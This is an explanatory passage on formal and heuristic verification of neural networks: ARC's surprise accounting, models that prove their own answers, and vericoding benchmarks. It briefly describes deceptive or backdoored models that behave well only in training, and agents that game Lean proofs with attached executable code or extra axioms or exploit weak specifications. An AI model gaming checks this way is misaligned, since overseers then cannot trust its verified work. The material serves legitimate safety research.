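Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the proof describes each neuron only by its strongest feature. *Interactions between crosscoder features* therefore adds a penalty for the other features to the crosscoder's training loss. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. At one layer, keeping only each neuron's strongest feature preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

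This method trains for a shorter proof, but it trains the explanation's parameters and keeps the model fixed. Applying a similar penalty to the model itself would be closer to certified training. The bounds are informative for some single layers but vacuous for the whole model, so even at 33 million parameters the method does not yet prove anything about the model's overall behaviour.

### Estimating errors instead of bounding them

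The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the work on compact proofs and concluded from it that provable guarantees for large networks are "unworkable as a long-term goal" (*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*). A proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interact, including accidental ones, and mathematicians find it very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though almost everyone expects it.

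ARC wants to replace the proof with a heuristic explanation, which gives a best guess on the assumption that the only structure is what somebody has pointed out. For example, the guess for π is that each digit from 0 to 9 appears one tenth of the time. If somebody later finds a pattern, the guess changes.

For example, suppose a network has a margin of 5, and 10,000 unexplained terms each raise or lower it by 0.01. A proof must allow for every term lowering the margin, which would reduce it by 100, so the proof fails. If the signs are independent, the terms typically add up to about 1 in either direction and almost never reach 5. On the model that finds the largest of four numbers, ARC's heuristic explanation came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

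If something links the signs in this calculation, the total could still reach 100, and an explanation that missed the link would be badly wrong. Someone planting a backdoor would have good reason to create such a link. A heuristic explanation is therefore not a certificate in the sense of the earlier sections. How far we can trust it depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for structure.

To guide that search, ARC proposes to score explanations by their total surprise, measured in bits:

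total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Its example is a random-looking circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

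An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which already makes the result much less surprising. The last explanation is a proof and accounts for the result completely, because either a statement or its negation is always true. ARC does not expect every good explanation to be a proof. For a circuit that computes a cryptographic hash, the best available explanation may be that the output behaves like random bits.

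### Searching for the explanation during training

ARC expects to find explanations by gradient descent on the total surprise, in parallel with training the model. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the reasoning. It assumes that a checker can score any proposed explanation quickly, and ARC hopes that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model it explains. If a developer found the model by trying random parameters, finding the explanation the same way would take no longer. If the developer instead made small random changes and kept those that lowered the loss, finding each update to the explanation would have to take no longer than finding the corresponding update to the model. Given a good explanation of the current model, a small change to the model should require an equally small change to the explanation. Gradient descent is more complicated, but ARC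 thinks it very plausible that the argument extends to it.

Building an explanation step by step during training can greatly reduce the search needed to find it. Suppose training takes 1,000 steps, and each step requires one of at most 1,000 possible changes to the explanation. The search then tries at most a million candidates. Somebody who receives only the finished model, with no partial explanations to build on, could face up to 1,000¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. The path that training took therefore contains information that the final parameters may not reveal. Saving every intermediate model and explaining them in order later would preserve that information too, so the advantage depends on access to the path. ARC also wants the explanation to reflect how the model came about because that history could expose a backdoor.

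ARC points out that the hope that an explanation will be no larger than the system it explains is false in general. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off under rules that take about 200 bits to write down, but the explanation for some regularity on the grid might be a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits to describe than the rules do. A search limited to explanations no larger than the rules would miss it.

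ARC responds by counting the computation needed to run the model as well as the model's size. The regularity is noticeable only if the pattern often arises by chance while the grid runs. In that case, a search through random patterns should also find it, using as much computation as the simulation does. The revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more work than finding and running the model. ARC had neither a clear counterexample to this conjecture nor a strong argument for it.

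ARC cares about explanations because they could distinguish behaviours that look identical. For example, a model may predict that a camera will show a smiling face because it predicts that a person will be standing there, or because it predicts that somebody will tamper with the camera. Testing the prediction alone cannot distinguish these cases, but a specific enough explanation could.

#### The 2025 critique and ARC's reply

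David Matolcsi, a former researcher at ARC, published a series of posts in 2025 on the obstacles to this plan. A language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and an explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact about the data, with no deeper explanation. Matolcsi objected that if brute facts are allowed, "the model behaves well when asked to" might also be accepted as one. That behavior would then go unexplained, even though it could be deceptive. He also argued that an explanation of limited size needs a rule for what to explain, and that nobody knew how to construct one.

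ARC's position in 2026 is more ambitious. It expects to explain everything that follows from computation alone and to accept brute facts only about the outside data, preferring the simplest of these. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters to record, while a statement that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model, so a method that favours simple facts would exclude it. For a model with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single explanation of about the same size that helps to answer typical questions about the model. The explanation could leave out unimportant details, because the estimator could work them out by using more computation on a question. This answers Matolcsi's worry about what to leave out, but it makes success depend even more on whether anyone can find such complete explanations.

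Paul Christiano, who called verification "not clearly doomed" in 2018, returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He considers this bet very likely to succeed, citing mathematics and physics, where people have eventually understood nearly every surprising result of this kind. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives it less than even odds.

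He personally estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI outperforms its researchers. He also thinks that, if the approach fails, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Nobody can yet do for a large model what the plan requires. Christiano gives GPT-5.6 as an example. Anyone can run it on random mathematics problems and count the correct answers, but nobody can predict the count by analysing how the model works.

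If the plan succeeded, Christiano wants to use explanations to predict how a model will behave in new situations, for instance whether it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, and then use those predictions to define a better loss for training. Certified training similarly uses a sound bound to define its loss. ARC would give up soundness in the hope of handling models for which no useful bound exists.

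### Models that prove their answers

A user with one question may not need a guarantee about the whole model. If the model gives a proof with its answer and a trustworthy program verifies the proof, the user can rely on the answer without understanding the model. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to give such proofs in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*.

The model receives an input x and gives an answer y. A verifier, which here is a program that checks answers and not networks, may then ask the model a series of questions before it accepts or rejects y. People write the verifier by hand for one task and prove two facts about it:

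- **Completeness:** some prover can always convince the verifier of a correct answer.
- **Soundness:** no prover, however powerful, can convince it of a wrong answer with probability greater than a small number s.

A model's verifiability is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, for which it convinces the verifier that its answer is correct. If the verifiability is β and the soundness error is s, the model must answer correctly on at least a β − s share of inputs from that distribution. Soundness holds for every input and every model, whereas verifiability is an average over the distribution. A badly trained model will therefore often fail to prove its answers, but it will hardly ever get a wrong one accepted.

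Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3, because

−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

The verifier can check this equation and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any common divisor of the two numbers must also divide the left-hand side, so none can be larger than 6. If the model answered 12, the check would fail because 12 does not divide 30. If it answered 3, no pair of integer coefficients would satisfy the equation, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. For this task, s is zero.

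They trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters in several ways. In transcript learning, the model imitates examples that include a valid proof. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answer and proof, and training makes that text more likely only if the verifier accepts it. This method needs no example proofs, but it works only if the verifier already accepts some of the model's attempts. A third method adds some intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the examples, and the model learns to write these steps before the proof.

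| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The second model answered almost every question correctly but could prove only three fifths of its answers, a gap also seen in image classifiers. Training for proofs lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Training with verifier feedback took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for the method with intermediate steps. The benefit of verifier feedback is also hard to determine, because different parts of the paper give the starting point as 40%, 48% and 60.3%.

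Example proofs can be hard to get for other tasks. One remedy is to start with a proof and construct a question it answers. For example, multiplying primes together produces a large number whose factors are already known, which avoids the hard problem of factoring it. Amit and colleagues warn that the model may then learn patterns specific to how the questions were constructed and do worse on questions that arise in other ways.

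They describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a standard way to train language models on mathematics and code, as an implementation of their learning method. In practice, many of these rewards come from comparing the answer with a known one or from running tests. Training on such rewards can make a model more accurate, but it does not give the user a proof when the model answers a new question.

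The method also needs a verifier for each task, and each model in the study handles only one task. In theory, an interactive proof exists for any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, but the prover may need an impractical amount of time. No such theorem applies to questions without a precise definition of a correct answer.

### Software that comes with a proof

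Programming is the most developed case, because programmers already have languages for stating what a program should do and tools for checking proofs about it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and colleagues, 2025) defines vericoding as writing a program that meets a formal specification, together with a machine-checked proof that it does. The study tested nine language models on thousands of these tasks in three languages, Dafny, Verus and Lean. An automatic solver fills in much of the proof in Dafny and Verus, while the model has to write more of it in Lean. On most tasks, each model had five attempts, and it saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

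| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

People usually quote the left-hand figures, but a user with one model should expect the right-hand ones. Likewise, on an older Dafny benchmark where models only add the proof to an existing program, reported success rose from 68% in 2024 to 96% in 2025, but the later figure pools several models. The best single model reached 89%.

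Models are now far more capable, so these rates are mainly a baseline. Newer benchmarks are also harder, which makes it hard to measure progress by comparing percentages. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tests agents on whole projects rather than single functions. Its benchmark has 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications in total, and a project counts as solved only if the agent proves every one of its specifications. The best system tested solved 27 projects when it had to write both the code and the proofs. Ten projects went unsolved by every system, with or without working code to start from. The agents did worst on specifications that link several parts of a project, because they tried to prove each specification separately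 instead of building general lemmas that many proofs could share.

Vero also tests, for software, whether it helps to choose the program and the proof together. Agents that wrote their own code could avoid an algorithm that was hard to verify by choosing a simpler one that met the same specifications. Dijkstra recommended this freedom, which a verifier of a fixed network lacks. On the harder projects, though, agents rewrote one part of the code and broke proofs elsewhere.

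#### What the proofs cover

A machine-checked proof guarantees that a program meets its specification for every input, but the specification may be weaker than its writer intended. For example, if a specification requires a sorting program to return a list in increasing order but doesn't require the list to contain the original items, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% translated the original task poorly, so roughly a quarter of the proofs did not establish what people had meant to ask for.

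One specification in Ye and colleagues' benchmark requires a bank program to give each newly created account a balance of zero. On its own, this would allow the program to empty every other account at the same time, which only further specifications can rule out. The benchmark also lets agents prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the reference code is wrong, which revealed several errors that its creators had missed. An AI prover can therefore help find some bad specifications, but not those that are consistent but incomplete.

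The proof can also be about something other than the program that runs. Lean lets a programmer attach separate executable code to a definition, so a proof may cover the definition while the computer runs the attached code. An agent can exploit this, or add an axiom that makes the proof easier. Ye and colleagues screen for both. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) puts every finished proof through five checks, followed by manual inspection of a random sample. Two of the five are meant to catch proofs that pass the mechanical checks without being genuine. The proof checker is still the most reliable part of the process, but a person or another model has to confirm that the proof is about the right thing.

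Each of these proofs covers a single output, not the model that produced it. A proof that a sorting program is correct gives no reason to trust the same model's next program, or its advice on a subject without a verifier. It also doesn't cover what an agent does besides writing the program, such as copying files it was not supposed to read. A gatekeeper could also require a proof that each of those actions follows the rules, but only rules that somebody has written down.

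Training on a checker's decisions might even worsen behaviour that the proofs don't cover. A program that exploits a gap in the specification gets the same reward as one that does what people wanted, and is often easier to write and prove. A model trained this way could get better at finding such gaps while all its proofs remain valid.
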